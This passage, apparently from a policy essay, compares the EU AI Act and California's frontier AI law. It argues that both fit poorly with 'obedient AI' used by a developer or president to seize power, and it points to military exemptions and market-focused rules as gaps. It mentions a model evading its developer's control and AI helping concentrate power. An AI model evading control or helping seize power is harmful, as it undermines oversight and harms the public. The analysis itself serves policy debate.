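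The European Union's AI Act takes the model-based approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

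California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the company-based approach but mixes the two. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million, so two companies could train the same model and face different rules. The larger one must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, and such an employee could expose the kind of plot Davidson and colleagues describe.

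Neither law fits obedient AI well. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helps its developer seize power does not evade that control, so it would count only if it also caused another listed harm, such as a deadly attack with a biological weapon. The European act covers models mainly when a company puts them on the market, which a plotter with exclusive access might avoid doing.

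The European act also exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the Californian one regulates developers rather than armies. A president who replaced his officers with loyal machines could therefore fall outside both laws. The law most likely to stop him would limit what an army may buy and whose orders its machines may follow, and a legislature would have to pass it while he still needed the officers.
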